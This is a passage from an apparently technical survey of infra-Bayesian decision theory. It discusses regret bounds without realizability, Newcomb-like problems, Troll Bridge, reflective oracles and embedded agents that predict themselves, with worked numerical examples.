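The prior also had to be very wrong for the Bayesian agent to choose the trapped lever. The regret figures imply that in the risky world this lever had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe per pull, an average loss of 10. If an agent thinks the world is risky with probability *q*, it values the trapped lever, which otherwise pays better, at 0.7 − 10*q* and the safe lever at 0.3. It therefore prefers the safe lever once *q* exceeds 4 percent. A Bayesian agent that thought the two worlds equally likely would have been cautious too. The experiment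 shows that the worst-case rule protects an agent from a confident mistake about risk, but a moderately uncertain prior would also have done so here.

Aryal and colleagues measure regret against someone who knows the true world, and they concede that by this standard their agent's regret grows in proportion to time. This is consistent with the theorems. In the test with the two ranges, the best possible guarantee was 0.4 a round, and the agent secured it from the first pull. Its regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense, measured against that guarantee, was zero, even in a world where it lost 0.3 a round compared with someone who knew the true world.

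### When the world is better than the hypotheses require

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical essay, is about that gap between the two kinds of regret. It examines how much can be proved about an agent whose hypotheses only partly describe its world, and calls the available guarantees "pretty weak", though better than those of classical theory.

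In one of the essay's examples, an agent chooses between X, which loses nothing, and Y, which loses 1. It then sees a digit, and loses another 10 if the digit is 1. The digits don't depend on its choice, so it should always choose X. Suppose each of its hypotheses confines the probability of a 1 to some range, the same for both actions, and lets it vary within that range. One possible policy chooses Y for as long as the digits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and switches permanently to X when the pattern breaks. In a world where the digits alternate forever, this policy loses 1 unnecessarily every round, yet it has almost no regret under any of the hypotheses.

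- If the highest allowed probability of a 1 is below 0.99, the pattern soon breaks. Each pair of digits continues it with probability at most 0.99, so the agent spends no more than 200 rounds on Y on average. Over a long life this is negligible.
- If the highest allowed probability is 0.99 or more, the pattern can last, but it isn't the worst case. It costs the agent 6 a round on average, 5 for the digits and 1 for choosing Y. A steady run of 1s costs at least 9.9 a round, and then the agent plays X almost from the start.

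The policy therefore counts as having learned the class, although it fails completely in a world that satisfies some of the hypotheses. The essay states the example for a wider class, in which the range can differ between X and Y, but the example doesn't quite work there. One hypothesis in that class guarantees a 0 after X and doesn't restrict the digit after Y. Under this hypothesis, the alternating pattern gives the foolish policy a loss of 6 a round, while always choosing X gives a loss of 0, so an agent that learns the wider class can't follow the policy.

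Richer hypotheses also help in other cases. Suppose the digit is 0 at every position divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25, and 1 elsewhere. A bad policy might choose Y whenever it sees this sequence. Suppose also that the agent has the hypothesis that positions divisible by 4 or 9 always hold a 0 and that the others are open. In the worst case this allows, all the open positions, 66.7 percent of the total, hold 1s. The actual sequence has 1s at only 60.8 percent of positions, which saves the agent about 0.59 a round compared with that case. But the policy loses 1 a round by choosing Y, which is more than the saving, so it does worse on the actual sequence than in the supposed worst case. Its regret under this hypothesis is at least 0.41 a round, so an agent that learns the class has to avoid the policy, even though the hypothesis describes the sequence only partly. An ordinary learner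 whose hypotheses all have finitely many states isn't protected in this way, because every one of them makes the sequence vanishingly unlikely.

The guarantee thus protects an agent as long as its hypotheses account for most of the reward available to it. Suppose its best true hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.4 per round, but the agent actually receives 0.9, or 0.8 if it touches a hot stove. Because 0.8 exceeds the guaranteed 0.4, an agent that touches the stove every round has no regret, even if it learned long ago that stoves burn.

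The essay considers adding hypotheses that limit how bad everything apart from the stove can be on average, but finds no good way to state them. A limit over every hundred rounds fails if good and bad periods keep getting longer. The agent cannot test a limit over its whole life in time, and the essay compares such a limit to the hypothesis that the stove will burn the agent for half its life and then turn things to gold.

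A commenter replied that an agent touches the stove to explore, and that early chemists might have looked as foolish, though their experiments led to fertilizers and medicines. The author answered that this agent had finished exploring the stove, and that it was odd for a change in the weather to cancel the guarantee. The commenter granted that the regret bound permits the behaviour, but thought that natural algorithms wouldn't show it. An algorithm like Kosoy's follows the best policy under some plausible hypothesis, so it touches the stove only if touching it looks worthwhile under that hypothesis.

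The commenter then looked for a stronger standard that would forbid the behaviour outright. One candidate required the agent to converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise enters the world. This failed because a vague hypothesis and a more detailed version of it can both be true, and often no policy is optimal for both. The commenter finally suggested that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be entitled to stop testing the stove.

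The author wrote before Kosoy had published her bandit bounds. Later theorems bound how quickly regret shrinks, but they compare the agent with the same guaranteed value, so the criticism still applies. It is serious for the reduction because people who want to know how Emmy should act in a world too big for her want her to avoid plainly wasteful actions, and the regret bound alone doesn't ensure this. The commenter's point about natural algorithms is plausible, but someone would have to turn it into a theorem.

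### A prior that is rich and cheap to use

The essay's author also doubted that an agent smaller than its world could hold hypotheses detailed enough to prevent such failures, and suspected that theory has little to offer on what is realistic. *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, a companion piece from February 2023, discusses these broader doubts.

Kosoy recognizes a version of this gap. An agent needs a prior that covers many kinds of world, and it must find good plans under that prior with limited computing power. Her bandit bounds and those she proved with Appel don't close the gap, because they count rounds of experience but not the computing time the agent needs between rounds.

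The commenter under the essay thought it natural to assume that a suitable prior exists. One candidate is AIXI's simplicity prior, restricted to programs that run within a time limit. The objection is that planning with this prior takes too long. For example, an agent might have the full source code of a password terminal that stores only a scrambled version of the password. The agent has nothing left to learn about how the terminal works, but unscrambling the password may still take an impossibly long search. The commenter thought this obstacle depends on deep and rather accidental facts of complexity theory, such as P ≠ NP, and could easily disappear for some variant of the prior.

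The commenter's other evidence was deep learning, where simple algorithms do well across very different domains. It seems likely that some mathematical regularity explains this, and AI progress since then has strengthened the evidence. But that regularity might explain only why networks learn what they do from the data people give them, without providing a prior with regret bounds. The commenter also suggested letting an agent reason about hypotheses symbolically, as people do, so that it could consider many more than it could simulate.

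### Other ways to do without realizability

The most direct alternative to imprecise hypotheses is to accept an approximate model and add a penalty for its inaccuracy to the regret bound. The penalty grows with time, so a model that costs the agent one cent a round costs it $10,000 over a million rounds. Appel and Kosoy object that these bounds usually require the model to be nearly right everywhere. Realistic approximations tend to be good in some situations and useless in others. For example, a household robot may predict furniture well but people badly.

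Another possibility is that a good enough prior makes imprecision unnecessary. According to the critical essay, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already studied digit strings like Kosoy's, with a 0 in every even position, in 2011. They proved that a predictor using a version of AIXI's simplicity prior becomes confident of the 0s, whatever the odd digits are, even if none of its hypotheses is true. When the essay appeared, it was still unknown whether such a predictor also learns to predict the even digits when they are random and 0 only 80 percent of the time.

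How far this extends to agents that act is unclear. The essay describes a world that spells out messages in Morse code, promising the agent a large reward if it keeps taking an action that lowers its immediate reward until round 1,000. No reward comes, and new messages promise a larger one at round 10,000. A Bayesian agent with an unfortunate prior falls for these messages for a substantial part of its life. A simplicity prior might protect it, because the hypothesis that the messages mean the opposite is about as simple as the hypothesis that they are true. An infra-Bayesian agent with an equally unfortunate prior also falls for the messages, so in this case imprecision doesn't remove the need for a good prior. However, no computer can run the full simplicity prior, while even a small learner can hold the hypothesis about the even digits.

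Agnostic learning does not assume that any hypothesis is true. It compares the agent with the best option from a fixed list, judged in hindsight. This works very well for a bandit with a small number *A* of levers, where known algorithms have regret of order √(*AN*) against the best single lever, even if an opponent sets the payoffs. This guarantee is stronger than the infra-Bayesian one, because the best lever in hindsight earns at least as much as any lever could be guaranteed to earn in advance. Kosoy accepts that agnostic methods can handle bandits with few levers, and she developed her theory for cases with too many actions to try one by one.

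The advantage disappears when actions have later consequences. Tian and colleagues found multi-step problems in which regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps. Appel and Kosoy avoid this by asking only for the guaranteed value.

Hindsight is also a doubtful standard for an agent that others watch and respond to. The usual calculation measures what another action would have earned on each round, given everything that had happened up to then. By this measure, a guard whose employer already trusts him always does better by stealing, because the calculation leaves out how repeated theft would have changed the employer's trust.

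## Predictors and counterfactual choices

Kosoy's boldest claims concern Newcomb-like problems, which involve a predictor. She told Filan that updateless decision theory was supposed to handle all of them, but that nobody had fully defined it mathematically before infra-Bayesianism.

### One box or two

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take only the first of two boxes or take both. The second box always holds $1,000. The first holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty if the predictor expected it to take both. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the first alone. Agents that take both leave with $1,000, while agents that take only the first leave with $1,000,000.

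The usual hypotheses in reinforcement learning describe what the agent observes after each action. They can't directly express that a predictor knows what the agent will do. Kosoy's imprecise hypothesis leaves the prediction open and adds the strange assumption that the agent receives unlimited reward if the prediction is wrong.

| Agent's choice | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Lowest value |
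|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case is now always a correct prediction, so the agent takes one box. Without the clause, the lowest payoffs would be $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent would take both.

The clause never conflicts with experience, because a reliable predictor is never wrong. But it looked like a trick, and Kosoy admits that she introduced it ad hoc. She and Appel later found a more natural formulation. The hypothesis rules out a wrong prediction, so the set of distributions over what happens after one is empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gets a similar effect without infinities by leaving out the probability of impossible histories, so they add nothing to the agent's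 expected loss.

Modeling a predictor that sometimes errs requires a hypothesis that includes noise. If each correct prediction has a 1% chance of being flipped, the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of taking both is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

Success here is not evidence for the worst-case rule. Shah asked whether an agent that assumed the best would choose equally well if a wrong prediction brought an unlimited loss, and Kosoy agreed that it would. The agent chooses well because of the clause about wrong predictions, which must promise an unlimited gain to a worst-case agent and an unlimited loss to a best-case one. A worst-case agent that expected an unlimited loss from a wrong prediction would rate every policy equally bad.

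The version with unlimited reward also fails if the agent can randomize. If it tosses a coin to decide, either prediction is wrong half the time, so the coin toss appears to be worth an infinite amount. This is another reason Appel and Kosoy exclude randomized policies.

An ordinary learner can also solve Newcomb's problem easily if the problem is repeated. After trying both choices a few times, the agent knows that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, and it can act on this without a theory of predictors. Problems in which the reward depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances are a better test.

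### Paying the mugger

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads seems to have nothing to gain by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 499{,}950$$

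dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Kosoy's hypothesis again leaves the prediction unspecified. If the agent's policy is to pay but the prediction is that it will refuse, the agent proves the prediction wrong when the coin lands heads and receives an unlimited reward. This happens half the time, so the expected reward is also unlimited. The lowest expected value of paying therefore comes from a correct prediction and is $499,950. By the same argument, the lowest expected value of refusing is $0.

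The agent still pays after seeing heads, because its update rule continues to count the tails branch. If the predictor predicted that it would pay, the tails branch contributes $500,000 and paying now subtracts $50, which is half of $100. If the agent refuses, the worst case is that the predictor predicted this, and the total is $0. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would ignore the $500,000 and keep its $100.

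One reader asked how anybody could know that the mugger would really have paid on tails. The answer was to imagine the game repeated until the agent is convinced that it works as advertised. But repetition also makes the puzzle easier. After many rounds, an ordinary agent might conclude that it gets the million only if it paid the last time it was asked, and it would then pay to protect its reputation. That motive disappears in the last round, when a reputation is worthless, but an agent that has learned Kosoy's hypothesis still pays.

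### XOR blackmail and the cosmic ray

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect given that one takes it. It gets Newcomb's problem right, since people who take one box are usually rich. It gets XOR blackmail wrong. In this problem, a house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict what the owner will do, may send a letter demanding $1,000. The letter states that exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends it only if this is true.

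Owners who receive the letter and pay never have termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying doesn't remove any termites. An owner with a policy of paying receives the letter whenever the house is sound, and loses on average

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}990$$

dollars. An owner with a policy of refusing receives it only when there are termites, and loses $10,000 on average. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* works through the corresponding imprecise hypothesis and finds that the agent refuses. Causal decision theory gets this problem right too, but it fails Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. Infra-Bayesianism handles all three.

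An infra-Bayesian agent also avoids the cosmic ray problem, in which an agent rejects a path because it would take that path only if its circuits were damaged. Suppose the right-hand path is worth 10 and the left-hand path 5. Once in a million times, a cosmic ray sends the agent right and makes it cause harm valued at −100. If the agent otherwise always goes left, every trip to the right follows a cosmic ray, so the expected value given that it goes right is −100. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to its own policy, so instead of conditioning on going right, it computes the value its hypothesis implies for a policy of going right, which is 0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 100, or just under 10.

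This answer depends on a hypothesis that separates the cosmic ray from the agent's policy. The agent might also consider the hypothesis that going right causes the harm, which it could refute only by going right.

### A prediction that nothing tests

The basic theory fails on transparent Newcomb, in which the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the first box only if it expects the agent to take only that box if it sees the money there. An agent that would take only the full box therefore always finds it full and gets $1,000,000.

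But a wrong prediction can now go unnoticed. If the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the first one empty, and the agent never gets to show what it would have done with a full one. For an agent that takes both boxes whenever the first is empty, the values are:

| Plan for a full box | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
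| Take both | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst-case rule is indifferent between the plans. It guarantees $1,000 in a problem where the right plan earns $1,000,000.

The problem doesn't arise if the prediction concerns the empty box instead. Suppose the predictor leaves the first box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best plan is to take one box if the first is empty and both if it is full. The predictor can't show such an agent an empty box without being wrong, so the agent finds the box full and gets $1,001,000.

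Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates these cases pseudocausality. Informally, what the agent would choose in a situation that has probability zero must not affect what happens. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* defines a problem as pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any other policy that could produce only histories consistent with π* is also optimal. Transparent Newcomb fails this test. An agent that always takes both boxes produces only the history "empty box, takes both". That history is also consistent with the optimal policy of taking one box if the first is full and both if it is empty, yet the agent earns only $1,000. For pseudocausal problems, a theorem guarantees that a sufficiently patient agent that does as well as possible under the imprecise hypothesis also does so in the problem itself.

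One response is to call the other problems unfair. Any theory of choice needs a fairness condition, because one can always invent a predictor that punishes agents for using that theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed that in a fair problem, outcomes may depend on what an agent does but not on the algorithm it uses to decide. Kosoy suggested that pseudocausality might be a good enough fairness condition, though she wasn't sure.

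This response is hard to accept because the security guard's interview has the same structure as transparent Newcomb. A full box corresponds to getting the job, and taking both boxes corresponds to stealing. If the interviewer wrongly expects an honest applicant to steal, the applicant doesn't get the job and can't prove the interviewer wrong. Employers have good reason to care what applicants would do if hired, so the problem doesn't look as if it was contrived to make one theory fail.

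Kosoy also described two repairs and called both a little hacky. One gives situations that never arise an infinitesimal probability, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, an early account of the theory, sets the reward for a wrong prediction to infinity. It says that a reward of 1 per round forever would be cleaner and closer to learning theory, but would cover fewer problems.

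The other repair is to add noise. If the predictor fills the box 1 percent of the time even when it expects the agent to take both, an agent that would take only the full box will eventually find it full and show that the prediction was wrong. The chance that 100 such wrong predictions all go undetected is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and for 500 it is less than 1 percent. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems*, the two plans for what to do with a full box tie if there is only one round, but with enough rounds the agent prefers to take one box, and its expected result approaches the optimum. The noise can also come from the agent, if it sometimes does the opposite of what it intended and the box depends on the resulting action. Kosoy pointed out that learning algorithms often need such noise anyway, but she saw no deep justification for it.

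Real interviewers make mistakes and hire some thieves, so in practice the noise is often already present. But the agent needs longer to learn when these mistakes are rarer.

After the interview, Filan suggested that the theory deals with the statistics of environments rather than their internal workings. He expected progress on transparent Newcomb to require the right kind of logical uncertainty. Kosoy objected that her hypotheses do reflect how such problems work, so an agent should learn them much faster than by trial and error. Filan granted that "statistics" might be the wrong word, but he still thought the theory was about which actions look good across a probability distribution, not what logically causes a program to succeed. Kosoy partly agreed, because an agent's beliefs have to take a learnable form and can't be "a god-given system of logical relationships".

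Her reply is persuasive for an agent that knows only what it has observed. If the box is always empty, that agent never sees evidence that its plan for a full box matters. But Filan's objection is about an agent that could read the predictor's code, and that agent might work out that its plan matters without ever seeing a full box.

An agent can learn to solve transparent Newcomb by trial and error if it learns about plans instead of individual actions. Suppose it treats each of its four possible plans as a single option and commits to one each round before it sees the boxes. It will soon discover that two of the plans earn $1,000,000. The method becomes impractical as the number of situations grows, because the number of plans grows exponentially.

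### Games between copies

Another agent that runs the same program is a kind of predictor. Suppose two copies of one agent play a symmetric game repeatedly and neither can randomize independently. Each learns that the other always makes the same choice, and even a simple learning algorithm will then settle on the best outcome in which both choose the same action.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* extends this to games in which the copies have different roles. Each copy treats the other's behavior as produced by a predictor, which must foresee what the agent would do in every role before chance assigns one. The best policy then maximizes the average of the roles' utilities, weighted by the agent's prior probability of being in each. Suppose one copy can pay $10 to give the other $30. If the agent considers both roles equally likely, a policy of giving is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = $10, so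 it gives. If it assigns 80 percent probability to being the giver, the same policy is worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −$2, so it doesn't give.

Kosoy compares the prior over roles to a notion of fairness. Observations can't correct this prior, because the agent can't infer the probabilities of the roles from what it sees. She has not yet found a suitable class of such hypotheses that an agent can learn efficiently, and her proposals for agents that are similar but not identical are still conjectures.

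### Five-and-ten for a learner

A learner can avoid the original five-and-ten problem. If it repeatedly chooses between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note and always takes the five, it loses five dollars a round compared with the best policy, so its regret grows without limit. An agent with a useful regret bound therefore can't always take the five, whatever it can prove about itself. Kosoy told Demski that such bounds are easy to get when there are finitely many hypotheses and every round starts afresh. A standard bandit algorithm can treat each hypothesis as a lever, where pulling the lever means acting in the way that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

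So the learner, unlike the proof-searching agent, has a reason to test the belief that the ten is worthless. It has this reason because it plays many rounds and survives its experiments. If it chooses only once, or if taking the ten might destroy it, the bound gives it no reason to try. The puzzle also arises when the agent never reaches the situation it needs to learn about, as with the full box.

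Random experiments can also mislead a learner about an action it does try. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In reinforcement learning, a dumb reason could be a random experiment. The agent then sees an explosion every time it crosses as an experiment, although it could cross safely if it did so deliberately. It has to cross deliberately to find this out. An optimistic algorithm like Kosoy's would do so if its hypotheses distinguished deliberate crossings from random ones.

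### Troll Bridge and respect for logic

Demski considers that translation too unlike the original to be interesting. In the logical version, the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is better than staying. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's proof system is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and an explosion is worth −10. The system is in fact consistent, so crossing would be safe. Yet the agent stays, by an argument that again uses Löb's theorem:

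1. Suppose that the system can prove "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent must have found a proof that crossing is worth 10. The system can also prove that the agent crosses, by running its program, and hence that the result is −10. It has proved a contradiction.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. So if the statement in step 1 is provable, it is true.
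4. The system can carry out this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, it can prove the statement outright, and the agent stays where it is.

One reader objected that a consistent system could never prove anything so odd. Demski answered that a consistent system can still prove strange things under an assumption, in this case that the agent crosses, which it never does. The agent concludes that crossing would show its reasoning to be broken. A chess player would make a similar mistake by rejecting a good sacrifice because only a lunatic would play it and a lunatic would go on to lose. The problem affects agents that use probabilities as well as agents that rely on proofs, if they give probability 1 to whatever they can prove.

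Demski had listed Troll Bridge among the insights that infra-Bayesianism misses, because its agents don't have to respect logic in this sense. Kosoy asked for a scenario in which such an agent would fail as a result. Demski said he probably couldn't produce one, and found it quite plausible that her agents would cross, since they eventually discard any hypothesis that keeps them from doing so. He objected that this doesn't explain the correct reasoning. A highly capable agent presumably uses logic somewhere inside, and he wanted to know how it avoids the trap. Kosoy thought one could study the question with an infra-Bayesian form of logic, but she didn't know what would come of it.

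If the goal is only to have agents that behave well, Demski has conceded the main point. He still wants an account of how thinking should work, which a regret bound doesn't provide.

### Does anyone need a theory of counterfactuals?

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski moved closer to learning theory. He argues that an agent's counterfactual expectation (what it expects an action would bring about) should equal its conditional expectation (what it expects given that it takes the action). Otherwise, a bookmaker can exploit the agent. Suppose the agent's conditional expectation for an action is 5 and its counterfactual expectation is 8, and it uses the counterfactual one only at the moment of choice. Beforehand, the bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent for 5. The ticket pays whatever the action yields and is void if the agent does something else. At the last moment, the bookmaker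 sells the ticket back for 8, gaining 3 if the agent takes the action and losing nothing if it doesn't.

This seems to vindicate evidential decision theory, but evidential agents behave foolishly at Troll Bridge. Demski proposes that the two expectations agree almost all the time without responding to the same arguments. An agent could then learn from experience what its actions lead to, and still refuse to infer from a proof about its own sanity that a bridge will explode. He added that if his ideas about learning work out, they block a range of arguments like Troll Bridge, which depend on an agent never observing the case in question. He said he had felt for about a year that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", then added that this depends on the mathematics working out. One commenter doubted the argument about the bookmaker because the bookmaker is also part of the world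 and may affect what happens in it.

Others think there was never a problem to solve. One commenter on embedded agency compared counterfactuals to the question of how many grains make a heap, and suggested that people's sense of what would have happened may come from mixed experience and follow no simple rule, so every definition fails in some cases. Another said the problem goes away once one assumes that agents have incomplete models of the world and imperfect knowledge of themselves.

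The first view is plausible for everyday speech. Demski distinguishes everyday counterfactuals from those an agent uses to decide. "If it had rained, we would not have come" usually reports what somebody would have expected at an earlier time, and it can stay vague. But an agent that compares actions has to give each one a value, and five-and-ten and Troll Bridge show that some ways of doing so lead to bad choices. Imperfect self-knowledge isn't enough to prevent this, since the agent that fears cosmic rays isn't certain what it will do and still chooses badly. Counterfactuals may have no single correct definition, but designers still need to know which methods work.

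### The verdicts

Kosoy and Demski largely agree about what a well-designed learner would do after enough experience. They disagree about whether that settles the puzzles.

| Puzzle | Kosoy and Appel's approach | Those who want more |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail | Solved, if the agent's class contains the right hypothesis | Demski accepts that repetition solves many such problems, but wants agents that don't need so much training |
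| Transparent Newcomb | Solved with noise; without it, perhaps an unfair test | Open: Filan expects the answer to need logical uncertainty |
| Cosmic ray problem | Dissolved, because the agent assigns no probability to its own policy | Demski and Garrabrant accept forced experiments as a partial remedy |
| Games between copies | Solved in principle for exact copies; efficient learning and inexact copies are open | Demski still sees fundamental unknowns in how agents can trust one another |
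| Five-and-ten | Solved by repeated play without irreversible mistakes | Demski and Garrabrant accept this for banknotes, but not where predictors respond to a policy |
| Troll Bridge | No known failure, and no analysis of the logical version | Demski expects learners to cross, but considers the correct reasoning open |

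## Self-reference and reasoning about computations

A learner that crosses the troll's bridge by trial and error still has no account of how to reason about its own reasoning. Kosoy treats an agent's ignorance about itself as a case of non-realizability, and treats its ignorance of mathematics in much the same way. If she is right, both kinds of ignorance should behave like any other gap in a hypothesis class. Enough computing power should close them, and a learner without that power should manage with partial descriptions.

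### Predicting oneself

A program can contain its own complete source code through quining, the trick used in the five-and-ten problem, so an agent can have an exact description of itself. But no subroutine can correctly predict the next action of every agent that might consult it, because an agent could be written to do the opposite of whatever the subroutine predicts. Some agents are still easy to predict, such as a robot that always takes the ten-dollar bill.

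Demski and Garrabrant consider predictors that tell an agent what they predict it will do. Such a predictor can't be accurate if the agent defies every announcement. But if the agent goes left when told it will go left, and right when told it will go right, either announcement would be accurate, and the predictor can steer the agent by choosing between them. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent chose this pattern of responses, so it could have chosen one that suited it better.

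Kosoy's digit sequence, which reverses a forecaster's every guess, defeats even the prior behind AIXI, although that prior comes close to containing itself. No program can compute the prior's probabilities exactly, but a program can approximate them from below by printing higher and higher estimates, which never show how close they are to the true value. If the prior's hypothesis class contains every forecaster that a program can approximate in this way, it also contains the prior. But as Kosoy has pointed out, a class can include a forecaster and exclude its opposite. This class excludes the reversing sequence because reversing a guess requires determining whether a probability is below one half, and rising estimates can only show that it is above.

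### Agents that predict each other

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. If both could predict each other with certainty, Alice would copy Bob's choice and Bob would avoid Alice's, but no pair of choices satisfies both of them. Realizability can therefore be contradictory when there are several learners, whereas for a single learner it may only be unrealistic.

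Game theorists avoid the contradiction by having each player toss a fair coin. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by doing anything else. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theorist has told the players what to expect from each other, whereas a learner has to find out. They want a prior that gives some weight to the other player's actual strategy without specifying it from the start. Game theorists call the problem of finding such a prior the grain of truth problem.

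Reflective oracles solve it. An ordinary oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, but it can't answer questions about programs that use the oracle itself. A reflective oracle can. For a program *M* that always finishes and prints 0 or 1, and for any threshold *q*, its answer is

$$O(M, q) = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } P(M \text{ prints } 1) > q \\ \text{no} & \text{if } P(M \text{ prints } 1) < q \\ \text{either, possibly at random} & \text{if the two are equal} \end{cases}$$

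and *M* may consult the oracle too. Consider a program that asks whether it will print 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. If the probability were higher than one half, the oracle would say yes and the program would always print 0. If it were lower, the program would always print 1. Only exactly one half is consistent, and the oracle achieves this by answering at random. The diagonal argument fails because the oracle has given up certainty in the one case where certainty would refute itself.

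The same reasoning solves matching pennies. Alice asks whether Bob shows heads more than half the time and shows the side he favours, while Bob asks the same about Alice and shows the opposite side. If Bob favoured heads, Alice would always show heads, so Bob would always show tails, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out Bob favouring tails. Bob must therefore show heads exactly half the time, which requires Alice to do the same, and they reach the equilibrium without a theorist assigning it to them.

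Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to build agents that learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium even if they don't initially know which game they are playing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a broad class of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members, and an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. "Limit-computable" means that a program can keep revising its answers until each is right, though there is no general way to tell when an answer is final. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which is the main reason Wyeth and Hutter praise AIXI with such an oracle. They add that it is unclear how an agent with unlimited computing power would treat improvements to itself.

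Kosoy rightly objects that all the agents must share one oracle. The definition requires only that the oracle's answers match what programs do after receiving them, and more than one set of answers can qualify. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each asks an oracle whether the other will probably keep right, then keeps right if the answer is "yes" and left if it is "no". An oracle that answers "yes" to both is correct, because both then keep right, but so is one that answers "no" to both, because both then keep left. If one driver consults the first oracle and the other consults the second, they collide. These two would soon learn from experience, since "the other driver keeps left" is a simple hypothesis. In general, though, an agent with one oracle has no guarantee that its hypothesis class contains the strategies of agents with another. A manufacturer could coordinate its own robots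 by giving them the same oracle, but it could not do this for everyone else's.

Reflective oracles show that self-reference alone doesn't force an agent's hypotheses to be wrong. It does so when computing power is limited, or when agents lack a common oracle. This fits Kosoy's diagnosis that the trouble comes from complexity, and it counts against the idea that being part of a world is enough to prevent an agent from having a true model of it.

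### Universal agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle for their universes, the hypotheses that include the agent. Because a universe covers the agent's policy and the way it learns, the agent forecasts its own next action along with its next observation. They rely on a few new concepts:

- An embedded Bayesian agent starts with a prior over universes, updates it on its own actions as well as its observations, and plans using the resulting forecasts.
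- Two agents are structurally similar if knowing one's policy gives information about the other's. For programs, this means that a description of both together is shorter than two separate descriptions.
- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices go together with other agents' choices.
- In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are best given the similarities that really exist.

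Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the prior has a grain of truth, the agents' forecasts converge to the truth even while they are all still learning, and their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. They also construct a prior that meets this condition and covers every computable universe. They prove that a prior favouring short programs always makes an agent's own policy informative about its environment, because similar agents can be described by shorter programs than dissimilar ones.

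As a rough example, suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, and ten more bits are enough to specify that the other player runs the same program. A universe with two unrelated programs takes 2,000 bits, so it has far less weight, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible unrelated partners. Together, these universes outweigh the one with a copy by about 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so the agent starts out believing that it probably isn't playing a copy. It then sees the other player make the same choice as it does in ten yes-or-no decisions. An unrelated player would match each choice by luck half the time, so each match doubles the odds that the other player is a copy, and after ten matches the odds are about even.

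Now the two play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an unrelated player would cooperate half the time, the agent expects

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25 \qquad \text{defect: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$$

so it cooperates. Before the ten matches it would have defected. Standard game theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because it treats the two choices as independent. Kosoy's own account of games between copies doesn't need an oracle, but she has worked it out only for exact copies, whereas Meulemans and colleagues can deal with partial resemblance.

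Their agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends paying in XOR blackmail. Subjective equilibrium is also a weak standard, because an agent can be in one while holding false beliefs about actions it never takes. If it is convinced that the ten-dollar bill is worthless, always taking the five is the best response to its beliefs. So including the agent in its own hypotheses restores accurate prediction but doesn't by itself ensure good choices. The agent would still need a reason to test its beliefs about the untried action, which a regret bound provides.

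### Beliefs about what one has not yet worked out

An agent with a reflective oracle knows every consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant describe a more realistic agent that knows the exact laws and starting state of its universe but can work out only a little of what follows from them. This agent is smaller than its world, yet it has the true hypothesis, so realizability technically holds. Logical uncertainty is thus not quite the same as having no true hypothesis, although it leaves an agent just as unable to forecast.

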